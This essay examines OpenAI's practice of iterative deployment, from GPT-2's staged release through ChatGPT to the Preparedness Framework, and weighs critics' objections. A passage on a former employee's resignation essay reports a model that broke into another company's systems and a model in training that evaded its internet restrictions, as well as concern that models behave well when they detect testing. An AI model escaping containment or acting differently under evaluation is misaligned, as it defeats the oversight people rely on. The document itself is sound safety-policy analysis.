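# Iterative deployment of AI systems and the ethics of testing them on the public

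## What iterative deployment means and how it began

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successive AI systems into real use, learning from what happens, and changing the system and its safeguards before the next release. The term is most closely associated with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which has made the practice central to its safety strategy. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word and can therefore write essays, answer questions or produce computer code. People may ask such a program for almost anything, so its developer cannot foresee all its good and bad uses. Releasing early and adjusting is one way to deal with that uncertainty. Critics doubt that it is fair to the people who use the early versions, since they never agreed to take part in a test.

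### Ways to release a model

A developer who deploys iteratively releases a system it knows is imperfect, with safeguards it expects to revise, because it expects to learn from the release. The alternative is to test a system until the developer judges it finished, release it only then, and use what it learns from users mainly to make repairs.

Developers test before release in either case, so the contrast is one of degree. Pre-release evaluation means testing a model's abilities and behaviour before a given group gets access. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a disclosure scheme, OpenAI lists tests for dangerous abilities in chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and autonomous action, as well as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company worked on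 the safety of its model GPT-4 for more than six months between the end of training and the public release. Developers usually publish the results with the model in a system card, a document that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

A developer can also publish the model outright. A trained model consists of numerical parameters called weights, often many billions of them. Anyone with the weights and a strong enough computer can run or alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Solaiman (2023) writes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that downloadable models allow better outside research, but that their misuse is hard to track and users can more easily remove safety controls such as content filters. Weights can also become public before the developer intends. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers for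 a time before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after twelve days.

With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's machines. Users type into a web page or send requests from their own software through an interface called an API, and they receive only the model's answers. The developer can therefore record what people ask, filter it, limit the volume, cut off a customer, or withdraw a faulty version and restore the previous one (a rollback). The developer can do none of this with a copy that someone else has downloaded. A developer that publishes weights can still watch what people do with them and publish a better model later, but the old one remains in circulation with its faults.

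A developer may also deploy a model internally, which means that staff use it for real work before anyone outside the company has access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate phase between research and external release, with its own tests and monitoring. Staff learn from this use, but they are few, technically skilled and known to their employer, so they are a poor sample of the people who will eventually use the model.

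In a limited release, a company gives only selected outside users access to a system. In a general release, it gives access to anyone who signs up or pays. A staged release moves through such steps with pauses to observe. The company either opens one system to larger and larger groups or releases stronger and stronger versions of it. The best-known early case was of the second kind.

### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

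OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on the text of 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt for a page or more in coherent English, though even on familiar subjects only about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI declined to publish the full model, the training code or the dataset, and released only a much smaller version. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing.

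In its February post, OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but gave no schedule for releasing the rest. It first used the term "staged release" in May, when, as MIT Technology Review noted, it revised its stance.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released or shared at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (first reported as 117 million) | The small model, a technical paper and code for generating text |
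| May | 355 million (first reported as 345 million) | The medium model and a collection of outputs from all four sizes; the two larger models to selected partners only |
| August | 774 million (first reported as 762 million) | The third model, a technical report and a model-sharing agreement for other organisations to use |
| November | 1.5 billion | The full model with its code, and a program for detecting its output |

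Synced (2019), an AI news site, dates the last step of GPT-2's release to 5 November, nearly nine months after the first. OpenAI had trained the largest model before it released the smallest, so nothing it learned during the staged release changed GPT-2 itself. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, describes the pauses between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. The Stanford survey *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says they allowed time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

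In the May update, OpenAI listed what it was weighing at each step: how easily people could get coherent text out of each model size, how much human labour the process still needed, how soon others would build and publish something similar, how much demand there was for good uses, and what evidence of use "in the wild" had come to light. It also listed "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses". OpenAI published the model's weights at each stage, so it could not see what people did with GPT-2 on their own computers and had to rely on what surfaced in public.

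OpenAI turned to partners for the rest, and they had early access to the larger models. It named four in August. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the models' text, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect machine-written text. In one of the Cornell group's samples, 72 per cent of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, although a person had picked out the better ones, and 83 per cent judged real *New York Times* articles credible. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing models.

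When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported that readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.07 for the 355-million one. It cited the small increase over the 774-million model as a reason to go ahead. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because nobody could take the 774-million model back and only the added risk of the full model still mattered. But it also means that the August release had already settled much of the November question. Other findings were less reassuring. Middlebury researchers had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four different extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. OpenAI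 also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. That is weak evidence of safety for a model that anyone could run in private, though it does count against the more alarmed predictions of February.

Many researchers had objected from the first day to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, which broke a custom of their field. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, explains that the field expects authors to put their code and trained models online so that others can check the results and build on them. People treat a released model as scientific evidence and judge it by scientific standards, even if it is also a working machine. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported within a day that academic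 language researchers had reacted largely negatively, and that many thought the model was nothing special and OpenAI was after publicity. In posts that Packt Hub collected from Twitter, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and thwarting reproducibility, and Mark Riedl remarked that a model nobody can inspect looks more impressive than it is.

The digital-rights group EFF made the fullest case against how OpenAI had withheld the model, while leaving open whether withholding it was right. OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers without a rigorous assessment, and had let a few journalists try the full model but not academics, which produced headlines about a robot apocalypse that nobody could check. EFF also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means keeping a flaw quiet until the vendor has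 fixed it, and then publishing. Believable fake news has no vendor who can fix it, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. The later schedule and research partnerships answered part of this complaint, but not EFF's broader point that a single laboratory should not be the sole judge of the social effects of its own work. The Stanford survey later proposed one remedy, a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing theirs if they report something unflattering.

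OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been easier to make, and that considering how released models could be misused was the only sustainable path for the field.

A staged release by one company gains time only while other developers also hold back. The AI company Hugging Face and a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington did adopt similar policies for their own models. Yet by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Shevlane describes an undergraduate who reproduced it. Before November other developers had released larger models, so the last stage of OpenAI's release protected very little. OpenAI completed its schedule anyway, explaining that it wanted to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

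### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI did not release the weights of its next model, GPT-3. On 11 June 2020 it instead opened an API to the model as a private beta, limited to customers and researchers it had approved. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that the company had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell one. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over publishing the model: sales would fund research, few organisations could have run such large models anyway, and the company could respond to misuse by adjusting access, which it could not do with a published model. Both the commercial and the safety reasons favoured an API, so the choice alone does not show which mattered more to OpenAI.

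The arrangement gave OpenAI powers it had lacked with GPT-2. Before a customer's application could go live, staff reviewed it and asked how open-ended it was, who would use it and what the customer would do about abuse. OpenAI could also end access for uses such as harassment, spam or deception. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that over two years the company detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. By March 2022, when that post appeared, OpenAI had become confident enough in its monitoring to end the waiting list and let anyone in a supported country sign up.

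OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", without a gradual rollout. OpenAI (2022) described the release as the latest step in its "iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems", and said that lessons from GPT-3 and from Codex, a model for writing code, had informed the safeguards. It asked users to report bad answers in the interface, especially harmful ones they had not tried to provoke, and offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits for useful reports.

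The company had badly underestimated how many people would use the product. According to press reporting quoted by the programmer Willison (2023), some employees bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. A million people came in five days. Many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. The release that made iterative deployment famous was gradual only in that the underlying model was a modest advance on those customers already had. The number of people it reached rose abruptly, and by October 2026 a headline on OpenAI's *Engineering* page mentioned more than a billion users.

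### How OpenAI worded the policy

OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it began describing the approach in general terms. In February 2023 it wrote that it wanted "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", and that releasing weaker systems first would reduce the number of situations with only one chance to get things right. It called this "continuous deployment", and said it would change its plans if the harms of releasing came to outweigh the benefits.

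Two months later, in April 2023, OpenAI emphasized the limits of what it could learn in a laboratory and promised to release new systems gradually, with safeguards, to "a steadily broadening group of people". This statement did use the term "iterative deployment".

By March 2025, OpenAI was calling the practice a "principle". *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts it with the handling of GPT-2, which it attributes to an older belief that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, a co-author of the GPT-2 announcement, has disputed that explanation. The passage now refers to "outsized caution", but an earlier version, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, described the caution as "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. The statement also allows for exceptions if a future model proves too risky, such as releasing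 it only to trusted users.

*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), published in June 2026, does not use the phrase "iterative deployment". It assigns "deploying our systems, learning from how people used them" to the second phase of OpenAI's history and announces a third, in which the main question is how to make advanced AI abundant, affordable and safe for everyone. Six weeks earlier, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) had called iterative deployment a long-held strategy and one of the most important things the company had worked out, though not its only safety strategy. It also called the fear over GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" that had led OpenAI to discover the method. Given this recent endorsement, the phrase's absence in June should not be read as a renunciation.

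### The loop

Iterative deployment follows a fairly simple cycle, though the wording used to describe it has changed. A developer releases a model with safeguards: training that teaches it to refuse some requests, filters, rules of use, and limits on how much one customer may generate. People then use it for purposes they choose, and some of them report bad answers. Meanwhile, the developer runs classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds, over the traffic. Staff look into suspicious cases and review serious incidents afterwards.

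Developers may use evidence from a deployment to change the model. OpenAI says that answers ChatGPT users had flagged as incorrect were a main source of data for making GPT-4 more accurate. Sometimes the change comes only in the next model. OpenAI admits that it first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research object and filtered toxic material out of its training data less strictly than it might have, and it put more work into filtering for later models. Deployment can also change the rules of use. OpenAI had written its early guidelines with political disinformation in mind, and then had to deal with customers who were producing spam for dubious medical products. Finally, the evidence helps developers decide who gets the next model and when, a decision they now divide into a series of gates.

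A small case from the GPT-3 years shows the full cycle of iterative deployment. OpenAI feared that propagandists would use the model to write long misleading articles, as people had done by hand in earlier influence operations, so it capped the length of the text that customers could generate. It then ran a pilot with a few customers who wanted longer output, and OpenAI reports that the cap had made little difference to how often people broke the rules. The company published no figures from the pilot, so outsiders cannot check the result. OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading material written elsewhere might be the greater danger.

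## The argument for releasing early and the objections to it

The pilot with longer outputs went about as well as OpenAI could have hoped, since a cheap trial on a few customers corrected a mistaken fear. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment is that the development of AI as a whole can go the same way. The company made that case in February 2023 and again in March 2025, each time in a longer statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI that is generally smarter than humans. The reasoning rests on five claims, which are easier to judge apart than together:

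1. Laboratories cannot foresee how people will really use a system.
2. Society needs time to adapt to AI.
3. Progress is gradual, so lessons from one system carry over to stronger ones.
4. Early failures are small, and the developer can undo them.
5. Wide access does good.

The argument depends most on the claim about gradual progress. Without it, the other four claims might justify releasing today's chatbots, but they would give no reason to think that the practice of releasing early makes later, stronger systems safer.

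### Foresight and adaptation

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made "planning in a vacuum very difficult". This justifies a release only if some serious problems don't arise until large numbers of people use a system for their own purposes, so that no practical amount of testing would find them. The developer must also be able to detect those problems when they arise.

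Few critics deny that developers learn from live use, but they object to how much a company can excuse on those grounds. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), a *Fortune* article, includes several of these objections. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, found it strange that OpenAI seemed to be playing down theory when it could use every tool available. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, said that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before the developer has fully dealt with them. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the approach an excuse for not testing systems properly in a closed environment first.

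Nate Soares made a related point after reading a draft of the 2023 statement at the invitation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people might control very capable AI, told Altman that a developer can also learn a great deal by studying how its existing systems work inside.

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI says it assesses models both before and after deployment, and tests dangerous behaviour in secure settings with restricted capabilities. As a statement of intent, this meets Marcus's complaint, but it leaves open how much closed testing is enough. The claim that real use is unpredictable cannot settle that question, because a developer could make it just as readily after one week of testing as after six months.

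OpenAI expects a gradual transition to give people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adjust the economy and bring in regulation "while the stakes are relatively low". This works only if people adapt mainly through contact with AI rather than reports about it, and adapt about as fast as new systems arrive.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) argued that OpenAI was releasing systems faster than society was adapting to them. If OpenAI wanted society to adjust to each system, he wrote, it would release one, then wait until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned everything they could before releasing the next. Instead it had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot for its search engine Bing in February, and was about to announce GPT-4. In his view, nobody thought society had even partly adapted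 to any of these. He considered OpenAI gradualist only in that it did not do a lot of research in secret and then release everything at once.

A defender of OpenAI can answer that early release should be compared with developing systems in secret. If laboratories are going to build stronger systems anyway, the public will be better prepared if it encounters each one along the way than if it encounters only the last. This answer assumes that releasing a system does not affect how soon stronger ones arrive, but Alexander thinks release affects the pace a good deal.

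### Gradual progress

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI describes two ways AGI could arrive. If it arrives in one leap, weak systems can serve only as practice. If it arrives through a series of increasingly useful systems, the developer learns from each one how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company says reactions to the release of ChatGPT depended on which path people expected, with those who expected a leap seeing a setback for safety and those who expected gradual progress seeing a chance to learn.

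However, AI systems could become steadily more useful while the ways they fail change abruptly. Lessons from one system carry over only if the next one fails in similar enough ways that existing safeguards still catch the failures. A filter trained to detect spam from GPT-3's customers will probably help somewhat against a more fluent spammer, but not against a model that can break into other people's computers.

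Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, accepts that AI will not jump overnight from useless to all-powerful, but expects abrupt changes along the way. He thinks several have already happened, plausibly with GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research, and expects the most important ones to come later. New abilities may defeat the old safeguards and make a failure far more dangerous at the same moment, because one change causes the other. A small improvement can also have a large effect if it removes the last need for a human in some process. When a technology is improving exponentially, a developer that waits to see the effects before reacting will react too late.

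Soares went further. He did not believe that deploying a series of weak systems helps with problems that allow only one attempt, and he predicted sharp changes whatever release policy OpenAI chose, especially once AI systems can rapidly improve themselves. OpenAI concedes part of this in its 2023 statement, writing that AI able to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that it expects the final stages to go fast even if the transition starts slowly. The earlier releases are supposed to be preparation for those final stages.

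Trager raised a more practical doubt. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time, whereas some of OpenAI's systems could differ a lot from earlier ones. His preference for frequent small steps seems to clash with Alexander's advice to wait a long time. A developer could do both only if its models improved slowly overall, and OpenAI did not promise this in either statement.

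OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and says it may be wrong about how progress will unfold. For familiar kinds of misuse, the record so far supports the claim that lessons carry over, since OpenAI applied what it learned about toxic training data and spam to later models. But ChatGPT's first week shows that a small change between models can still be a sudden change for the public. Nobody can check whether the lessons carry over to the systems that worry Mowshowitz and Soares until those systems exist.

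### Small failures and wide access

OpenAI hopes that releasing early will reduce the number of situations with only one chance to get things right. This depends on early failures being small and reversible, which requires a model too weak to do great harm, a developer who notices trouble quickly, and harm that can be repaired. People easily forget the last condition when they talk about rollback. Restoring last month's model stops further damage, but it does not return money to someone who lost it to fraud.

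Mowshowitz distinguishes hosted systems from published weights. He argues that a company that hosts its model can release more aggressively because it has better options when something goes wrong. His example, GPT-2, only partly fits. He says it shows how a company can test a theory about misuse while still being able to turn the model off, but although OpenAI could have stopped the staged release at any point, it could not recall the sizes it had already published.

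For models that become too risky for ordinary release, OpenAI proposes to deploy them in constrained environments or to trusted users, or to release tools and technologies the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. These fallbacks are sensible, but they considerably narrow the claim that failures are small and reversible. The claim now covers only present systems, and the company commits to noticing when it stops being true.

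In 2023 OpenAI expected that more use of AI would generally do good, and that broad access would bring better research, less concentrated power and new ideas from more people. This supports early release only if the good uses outweigh the bad ones and waiting would lose a worthwhile part of the benefit.

Soares agreed that everyone should share in the benefits of AGI, but he opposed sharing access to the first such systems. He compared it to putting a nuclear bomb in every household, because he thought that whoever controlled an early AGI might be able to overpower the rest of the world. He favoured wide access only after that danger had passed. One can accept this argument without believing that current chatbots are comparably dangerous. OpenAI's supporters can reply that delay also deprives people of a system they would have used in the meantime, which is a good reply for present systems.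 Both sides could agree about releasing ChatGPT and still disagree about how close to AGI a system must be before access should be restricted.

### The race

Some effects of a release don't depend on how people use the model. Mowshowitz thinks these were the main effects of ChatGPT. Its release set off a large increase in spending on language models, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. A release can also help rivals imitate the model, and if one company releases models as soon as they are ready, others start to do the same. Withdrawing the model doesn't reverse any of these effects. OpenAI itself listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment in 2023.

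Alexander describes the harm from early release as "burning" the time left to prepare. In 2022, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, around 2043. By early 2023 they expected it in 2031, which would leave eight years instead of twenty for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals. Alexander suspected that they had overreacted. But even a chatbot that never misbehaves does damage if it draws in money and talent and so brings dangerous systems closer.

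He then tried to work out how OpenAI might defend its pace, though he admitted that he had not asked the company. One defence is that research on strong systems is more valuable than research on weak ones, so a careful developer with a two-year lead should keep going now and use the lead to slow down just before dangerous systems appear. A second is that if researchers find all the easy improvements in method now, further progress will require enormous computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. If they leave those improvements undiscovered, a moderately superhuman AI might find them and advance rapidly without anyone noticing. A third is the hope that a frightening but limited incident could prompt governments and researchers to act, which would be much better five years before the real danger than five months before.

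Alexander doubted all three defences. Leads in AI had not lasted. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, and start-ups soon matched its image generator DALL-E. The alignment researchers he had spoken to were already fully occupied with existing systems. All three defences also require companies that hurried in the early years to behave well in the later ones, when the temptation to profit will be greater.

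His evidence about leads counts against the idea of saving up a lead. It also somewhat weakens the objection to OpenAI's releases, because if rivals were only months behind, restraint by OpenAI alone might have gained only months. The objection is strongest for releases that changed what other companies thought was worth doing. ChatGPT was clearly one, and no later OpenAI product seems to have had as much effect.

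### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

When OpenAI restated its argument in 2025, it used GPT-2 as its example of a mistaken older approach. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had taken part in the discussions about that release, objected at once. In posts quoted by Nolan, he wrote that the handling of GPT-2 was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and many security experts had thanked it for its caution. He said none of that caution rested on the idea that AGI would arrive in a single leap.

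Brundage is right that the method was staged release. The absence of visible harm cannot settle whether the worry behind it was excessive. A developer that sees a one-in-ten chance of serious misuse should expect to find none nine times out of ten. Mowshowitz makes a similar point, that the concerns look silly only in hindsight and the purpose of releasing in steps was to find out whether they were justified.

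Brundage cared about this history because of the policy he thought it served. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which concerns are treated as alarmist and a company needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it acts on them, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. Evidence about a new model is usually thin in both directions, so the model will usually be released if the people with concerns must prove danger and held back if the developer must prove safety.

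OpenAI did not respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment. In the statement itself, OpenAI says that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize" and that it aims to develop safeguards early, even for risks that are not yet causing harm, which counts against Brundage's reading. But the company did not say how much evidence of danger would be enough to stop a launch.

### When a lesson is worth its cost

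A simple calculation avoids assigning the burden of proof to either side, and shows what they would have to estimate. Suppose that a developer can release its present model, generation 1, and use what it learns to make generation 2 safer. Let p1 be the chance that generation 1 fails in some harmful way and H1 the harm if it does. Let p2 and H2 be the same quantities for generation 2. Counting only harms, early release pays when

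p1 × H1 < (fall in p2) × H2.

The left side is the expected harm of releasing now, and the right side is the expected harm that the lesson prevents later. In an illustrative example, generation 1 has a 10 per cent chance of failing and would do 1 unit of harm if it failed, so releasing it causes 0.1 units of harm on average. Generation 2 would do ten times as much harm if it failed (H2 = 10), and without the lesson it would also have a 10 per cent chance of failing.

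| The lesson cuts p2 from 10% to | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost of early release | Does early release pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.1 | Yes, five times over |
| 9% | 0.1 | 0.1 | Break-even |
| 9.5% | 0.05 | 0.1 | No, it costs twice what it saves |

With these numbers, the case for early release depends on whether the lesson is worth more than one percentage point. The dispute about gradual progress is about the size of that value. A fall to 5 per cent is quite believable if generation 2 fails in the same ways as generation 1, but even 9.5 per cent may be too optimistic if it fails in new ways. The developer should also count only what it could not have learned from closed testing, a point Trager and Marcus would press.

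A race between developers can offset the benefit of early release. Suppose the lesson from an early release lowers p2 by five points, but the release also increases competition, and the resulting hurry raises p2 by four and a half points. The net reduction is half a point, which is too small to justify releasing early.

Greater danger in the future makes a given lesson from releasing now more valuable, so it does not by itself count against early release. If H2 were 100 instead of 10, the release would break even by lowering generation 2's chance of failure by a tenth of a percentage point. But generation 2 will also be the early release from which the developer learns about generation 3. If harm grows tenfold each time and the chance of failure stays at 10 per cent, the expected harm from a release rises from 0.1 units to 1 and then to 10, even though the trade may look equally good at each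 step.

### Robinson's essay

David Robinson wrote about that increase in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led transparency work on its safety team. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he helped draft the preparedness framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for twelve launches of its most advanced models.

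He argues that iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for trial and error, in which the company watches for trouble and then strengthens its safeguards. He says this has served the company well so far, but that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing larger as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

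Robinson drew his examples from the preceding months. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI tightened its security, but its controls failed again. According to a summary of this part of the essay by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a model in training got round its restrictions on internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, as it should have done. Robinson also mentioned that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had admitted switching off some of its own safeguards through a configuration error.

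Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson as calling his colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". He agreed with others who had left that AI companies are not careful enough, but thought the problem went deeper than particular rules or laws. He argued that Silicon Valley owes its success to extreme self-confidence, while dangerous technology calls for humility. He believed OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next and taking less care than it needed to.

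Robinson then cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano had written that the rapid acceleration of AI capabilities posed a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If that is so, Robinson reasoned, "the time for trial and error is over". There might be no next iteration after such a mistake, so developers would have to get things nearly right the first time.

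He proposed two remedies. The first was for AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026). The second was a new science of alignment, which he wanted in place before anyone builds markedly stronger systems. He said that researchers still have no complete definition of alignment, and that models may already be able to recognise a test and behave well during it. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, another Chinese account, adds that he expected the push for safety to come only from outside the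 companies.

The essay ends by describing the kind of future that some superintelligence enthusiasts call good, in which machines see New York or Chicago much as a person sees an anthill. Robinson did not want his children to live in that future. He wrote that AI companies must remember how to treat people well before they can teach a superintelligence to do so.

爱范儿 reports that many readers on the forum Hacker News were unimpressed and suggested that people discover their consciences once their shares have made them rich. Others replied that a person who can afford to speak may still be telling the truth. Robinson's finances have no bearing on whether trial and error guarantees failures, and he seems right that it does, because a method that finds problems by running into them must run into some. It is less certain that the failures must also grow. They will grow if capabilities outrun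 the safeguards, which he thinks is happening, and two failures of control within months are some evidence of that.

His examples do not fit public release very well, though. The models that escaped their limits were still in testing or training, so keeping them from the public would not have prevented the incidents. The incidents are evidence against running a laboratory by trial and error, and against confidence that developers can contain unreleased models.

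OpenAI replied, according to Reuters, that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that OpenAI was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The claim about holding models back had some basis, since Constantin notes that OpenAI had shelved the launch of its Astra model that same week after it failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI was making the other improvements after something had gone wrong, which is the method Robinson was criticising.

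OpenAI had left room for Robinson's conclusion three years earlier. In its 2023 statement, it mentioned malicious users, social and economic disruption, and the race as downsides of deployment, and wrote that the balance between upsides and downsides "could shift", in which case it would significantly change its plans. Soares had told Altman that this sentence was too vague to understand and asked him to spell it out, but the published version still gives no threshold. Alexander wanted firmer triggers for OpenAI's promises in general, so that the company could not change the criteria later. Robinson believed that the balance had shifted, but without a stated threshold, neither he nor OpenAI can show the other to be wrong.

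### Twelve launches

As a second illustration, take twelve launches, the number for which Robinson oversaw the safety reports, and suppose that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious failure. The chance that all twelve go well is 0.95 to the power of twelve, or about 54 per cent. The chance of at least one serious failure is about 46 per cent, even though a developer could accurately describe each launch as 95 per cent safe.

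Learning from each launch reduces the risk, but perhaps by less than one would expect. If the lessons from each launch cut the chance of failure at the next by a tenth, the chance of at least one failure in twelve launches falls from 46 to about 31 per cent. Without learning, the developer would need a chance of failure of about 0.4 per cent at each launch to keep the chance of at least one failure across all twelve down to 5 per cent.

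These figures may be acceptable if people can recover from the failures. On average, the developer will have 0.6 failures in twelve launches, and it can weigh their harm against the benefits of all twelve launches and the lessons learned. Most industries make a similar comparison.

The break-even formula does not work for failures that cannot be undone. It credits generation 1 with the harm that its lesson prevents in generation 2, which assumes that someone can still apply the lesson after a failure. If the failure is a permanent loss of control over AI, no one can. The harm then includes everything that the later generations would have been worth, so H1 is no longer small compared with H2. Averaging over many launches does not help, because the series ends at the first such failure. A developer therefore has to reduce this risk before release, using methods that do not depend on releasing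 the model to discover whether it will fail.

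## The stages between a finished model and general release

Before release, a developer has to judge whether a model could cause a failure that leaves nobody able to apply its lesson. Developers try to do this by moving a model in stages from research to use by staff, then to outside testers, selected customers and finally the public. Before each step, somebody reviews the evidence and may refuse to let the model proceed. OpenAI is the main example here because it has published its rules in detail and in 2026 had to apply them to a model at the highest level of danger in those rules.

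### The Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of ability. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, but in August 2026 it was still applying version 2's definitions, almost word for word, to a new model.

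| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training real help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
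| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outdoes human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, rates a model High if it could make an existing danger considerably worse and Critical if it could create an unprecedented one. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI had not yet determined which safeguards would be sufficient at that level, so the framework requires it to halt development of any Critical model until it has.

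Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests with warning levels fixed in advance. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they test a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more from a model after its release. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a trial in a biology laboratory.

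If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a report on safeguards. For malicious users, the report must show that at least one of three claims holds for every plausible known route to severe harm: users cannot get the model to help, the company will catch them before they do too much damage, or the people with access can be trusted. Because the report covers only known routes, it cannot rule out harm by other routes, and OpenAI's case for learning from release is that users do things nobody at the company thought of.

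The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without it, since the group has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can demand reports. In this chain, only the board can overrule the chief executive, possibly after a launch.

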